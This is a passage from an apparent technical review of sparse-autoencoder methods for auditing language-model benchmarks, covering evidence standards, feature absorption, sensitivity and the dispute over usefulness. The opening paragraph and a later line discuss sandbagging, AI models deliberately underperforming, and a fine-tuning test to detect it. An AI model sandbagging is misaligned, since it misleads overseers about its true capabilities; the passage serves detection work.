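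The most useful test for an auditor who can train the model is the one-answer method, which doesn't require finding the right feature. The auditor would train a copy of the model on a correct answer to one benchmark item and rescore it on the others, then repeat this with a model of similar measured ability that is known not to sandbag. A much larger gain in the suspected model would be a reason to investigate. Taylor and colleagues warn that performance may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform unless given a password than in models that underperform without having been trained to, so the lack of a larger gain wouldn't rule out sandbagging.

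## What feature evidence shows about capability

Suppose an auditor finds a feature labelled "percentage calculation" that fires on 50 problems in a maths benchmark, and the model gets 20 of them right. The auditor could claim that the benchmark contains percentage problems, that the model represents them as such, that it uses this representation to answer, or that it can or can't calculate percentages. These claims need increasingly strong evidence:

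| Claim | Evidence that would suffice |
|---|---|
| The items contain percentage problems | People who read the items agree |
| The model represents them as percentage problems | A feature or probe on the model's own activations picks out new percentage problems, even without the word "percent", and rejects other problems that contain the word |
| The model uses this representation to answer | Changing it changes the answers as predicted, changing matched controls doesn't, and the effect runs through a route that is active in normal runs |
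| The model has the general ability | It solves new percentage problems with different numbers, wording and formats, and without shortcuts |
| The model lacks the ability | It still fails after serious attempts to get better answers, such as clearer prompts, worked examples and training on a few correct answers |

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and graded the evidence for claims about how a model works. They rate features firing together as weak evidence, and a targeted intervention that has the predicted effect as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they also require controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways.

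### How weaker evidence misleads

A feature's label can be wrong even about what the benchmark items contain. For example, the low-scoring "C# code blocks" feature in a maths benchmark may have responded to braces in mathematical notation. Reading a few of the items would probably show whether it did.

A good label score also doesn't show that the model learned to represent something. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2026), who compared SAEs for ordinary language models with SAEs for models with randomised weights and found similar average scores in several settings. This can happen because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a feature can track the word "percent" in a model that has learned nothing about percentages.

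An intervention can change an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case of this from Makelov and colleagues (2024), and an invented example with two numbers shows how it works. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 on percentage problems and −1 on others, but no later layer reads it. The second number is 0 on every problem, but later layers would change the answer if it rose. The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ separates the two kinds of problem perfectly, thanks to the first number. The auditor takes another kind of problem, $(-1,0)$, and shifts it along this direction until its value matches that of a percentage problem, $(1,0)$:

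$$(-1,0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1)$$

The second number was 0 in both original runs but is now 1, so the answer changes. Copying either number alone from the percentage problem would not have changed the answer. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses its representation of percentages. To catch this mistake, the auditor can check whether the part of the activation that changed the answer ever varies in normal runs.

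A real effect on the answer may still depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues (2026), as cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, found that work on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B raised the F1 score on a sentiment test by 37.2 points with one prompt template and by 3.0 with another. Testing only one template would have given an auditor a poor estimate of the general effect.

It is hardest to show that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or a little training might still bring it out. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, correctly answered far more questions about hazardous knowledge when the prompt didn't tell it to underperform.

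### Why an inactive feature proves little

If the "percentage calculation" feature doesn't fire on a problem, the auditor can't conclude that the problem doesn't involve percentages or that the model failed to detect them. The dictionary may have no suitable feature, a narrower feature may have fired instead, the information may be in the reconstruction error, or the feature may be unreliable.

A feature is missing if the model represents a concept but the dictionary has no entry for it. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 entries on synthetic activations made from 16,384 known features. They chose a small dictionary because they expect real dictionaries to have fewer entries than a language model has features. At least three-quarters of the true features therefore couldn't have an entry of their own. Even in the best SAE design, the entries detected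 their closest true features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features.

The sparsity setting can also determine which features an SAE misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a smaller synthetic test by Chen and colleagues (2026) with 128 known features. A top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody knows the right number of features to keep per input for a real model.

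*SAEBench* (2025) explains that absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another. Every discount problem is a percentage problem, so a dictionary with a feature for each would need both to fire on a discount problem. If the percentage feature comes to mean "percentages, except discounts", only the discount feature has to fire. Its direction can include what the two features have in common, so the reconstruction need not get worse. Training for sparsity therefore favors the exception. *SAEBench* gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

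A word's first letter makes a good test because the right answer is always known. For each of the 26 letters, *A is for Absorption* (2024) compared a linear probe with the SAE feature closest to it in direction. No SAE matched the probes. The cleanest first-letter features came from SAEs with roughly 25 to 100 active features per token. Features in sparser SAEs tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while those in less sparse SAEs fired on more of the right words but also on more wrong ones. In one case study, a first-letter feature unexpectedly failed to fire, while another feature carried the information and affected the model's answer. Adjusting the SAE's settings reduced this problem, called absorption, but didn't eliminate it.

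Absorption can hide a weakness in a benchmark audit. Suppose a test has 60 ordinary percentage problems, of which the model solves 54, and 40 discount problems, of which it solves 12. If the broad percentage feature fires equally on all the ordinary problems and on none of the discount problems, the feature's score is 90%, while the model's accuracy across all 100 problems is 66%.

Information can also end up in the reconstruction error, $h-\hat h$, which has no column in the feature table. This can happen even when the reconstruction score is good, because a property can matter to the answer while accounting for very little of the variance. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance could completely lose a property that accounts for 0.2% of it. Rahman suggests a similar explanation for why jailbreak probes did worse on SAE features than on raw activations.

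A smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better features, either. In *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit, an SAE design that selects features one at a time, had the best reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true features overlap more, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved, but its features matched the true ones less well.

### Features that miss their own concept

A feature may be insensitive, meaning it often fails to fire on texts similar to those that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without labels, so an inaccurate label couldn't cause a low score. They collected 15 short excerpts that activated each feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity was the share of these new texts on which it fired.

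Researchers sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They could test only 2,061, because they excluded features that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened. Most of the tested features did well. But of the 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth.

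Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance doesn't explain most of these failures. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.85, only about 13 of the 1,347 would fire on five or fewer of their ten texts. Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't seem to explain them either. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

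Average sensitivity ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. A wider dictionary may therefore include more concepts but detect each one less reliably. Tian and colleagues had to exclude most of the rare features, which an auditor might need for a specific weakness.

If the auditor has labelled examples of a property, a linear probe can help explain why a feature is inactive. They can train one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions:

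| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe fails on the original activations | The model doesn't represent the property at this layer, or not in a linear form |
| The probe works on the original activations but not on the reconstructions | The information is in the reconstruction error |
| Both probes work, but no feature fits the property | The dictionary has no separate entry for it |
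| Both probes work, and a narrower feature fires where the broad one doesn't | Absorption |
| Both probes work, and no other feature takes over where the broad one doesn't fire | The feature is insensitive |

None of these results shows whether the model can calculate percentages. For that, it is much simpler to give it new percentage problems.

### Why an active feature proves little about skill

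Bohacek and colleagues measure how well a model did only by its benchmark scores, and use the activations to divide those scores among features. They discuss this distinction under the heading "Concept Activation Is Not Capability".

*Qwen-Scope* makes the stronger claim that each active feature can be interpreted as a "micro-capability". On this view, a benchmark's footprint shows which capabilities it tests, and two benchmarks with similar footprints test similar capabilities. The paper's introduction is more cautious and presents features as a possible vocabulary for the information in a model's internal state.

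The evidence better supports the cautious description, that the features show what the model recognises in a question rather than whether it can solve it. Recognising a percentage problem probably helps the model solve it, but the model still has to choose the right total and divide correctly. People can likewise recognise a sentence as Croatian without being able to read it. The features also can't explain why the model solves a question on one attempt and fails on the next, because the Qwen Team recorded them before the model started to answer.

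Model gaps are an even simpler counterexample. If an active feature amounted to a capability, there couldn't be any.

### What would justify calling a feature a capability

It would be reasonable to call features "micro-capabilities" if they were better than simpler information at predicting what a model can do. To test this, an auditor could fit a feature-based predictor on half of a benchmark and use it to predict which of the remaining items the model will solve. The auditor would then compare it with a baseline that uses each item's length, its topic and the share of other models that solve it.

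Suppose the baseline ranks a random solved item above a random failed one 80% of the time. If adding features raised this to only 81%, we would learn little new about the model's abilities. A rise to 88% that also held on a new test of the same skills would be much better evidence. In a study of GPT-2 small, features predicted failures about as well as raw activations did, but all the sentences tested the same skill.

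Predicting the results of an unseen model is harder. Features from a separate reader model are the same for an item whichever model is tested, so they might predict which items are hard, but they can't predict which of two models will do better without some information about the models. If the features come from each model's own dictionary, the auditor has to match them across dictionaries, and Bohacek and colleagues found that two dictionaries agreed only at the level of themes. Features would also have to beat a fairly strong baseline, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict a model's other benchmark scores fairly accurately from just five scores.

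The Qwen Team's own results don't test this. Their correlations for redundancy and overlap concern whole benchmarks, not a model's success on particular items.

An auditor could also use training to test whether a feature represents a skill or only its topic. For example, they could train a model on percentage problems until its accuracy on new ones rises from 40% to 80%, then compare its features before and after. If the "percentage calculation" feature fires on the same problems with the same strength as before, it probably represents only the topic. A feature is more likely to be part of the skill if it changes as accuracy rises but doesn't change after the same amount of training on other problems.

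### The dispute over usefulness

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* and said it would give SAE research lower priority. According to *Position*, the team was responding to two large evaluations. One was the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which adding SAE probes to standard probes did not improve results on average. In the other, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and found that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model's output include a chosen concept.

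In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept these results but argue that the results apply only to tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for. They expect SAEs to do worse at detecting known concepts because the reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

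SAEs seem more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters. *Position* gives the example of a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) for finding which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as a news headline's engagement. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the features that predicted the outcome, and used those features' labels as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model did, and human raters found them more helpful. An auditor who searches for features associated with wrong answers is using much the same method.

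Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features do less damage in this kind of search, because once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can check the texts for it directly, without the activations. This is a good reason to trust findings that pass the check, but it doesn't help with concepts the search missed. If the dictionary has no feature for discounts, the auditor may never think to check discount problems.

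Peng and colleagues have also softened their position. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the 2025 version of their paper as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The 2026 version is called *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* and mentions increasingly positive results for known concepts, especially when cost matters. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will still consider known concepts, such as a behaviour to steer, the more important problem.

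The Qwen Team also claims that SAEs are useful for known concepts. *Qwen-Scope* presents them as tools for steering, classifying data and improving models during training. Its English toxicity classifier works well with only a few features, which makes its decisions easy to trace. But to answer the objection from Google DeepMind's team, the classifier would have to beat a probe trained on the same labels, or match it with fewer resources.

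Google DeepMind continued working on the method and released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. Bohacek and colleagues did their work at the company, except for their experiments on Llama models.

Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in tasks, baselines and the information each method receives. For example, they cite a test that steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from raw activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

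They recommend starting with a supervised probe when the goal is to predict a known property, and trying directions from raw activations before using an SAE when the goal is to control outputs. They find SAEs more compelling for discovery, for comparisons across many questions, or where an SAE has shown an advantage in precision or efficiency. On this advice, an auditor who suspects that a model prefers the longest option should start with a probe or an edited test, and one who has no idea why the model fails should start with features.

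### Which models the audits leave out

Most published benchmark audits with sparse features use open models of about 2 to 30 billion parameters. Bohacek and colleagues analysed five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model with a *Qwen-Scope* dictionary has 35 billion. Anthropic has studied much more capable models internally, but its SAE work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined behaviour in safety tests, not the coverage or weak spots of capability benchmarks.

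It is unclear how well the method works on stronger models. They may represent more concepts and need wider dictionaries, but Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, and they tested none with more than a million features. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes to analyse. A model that solves 98% of GSM8K fails only about 26 problems, which is few for a search across tens of thousands of features, and some of those failures may be errors in the answer key.

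Long tasks also limit what feature evidence can show. An agent that repairs software may read files, run tests and revise its work over many thousands of tokens, and it can fail at any step. Bohacek and colleagues analyzed Qwen3-4B on two such benchmarks, SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench. Because their method averages features over the input, it can show which kinds of task the model does badly on, but not where in a task it went wrong.

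Auditors could use public dictionaries to partly test whether a weakness or shortcut found in one model also appears in larger ones. Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, so an auditor could run the same benchmark and the same search at every size. If the weakness or shortcut shrinks steadily as the models grow, it would be risky to assume that a much larger model has it.
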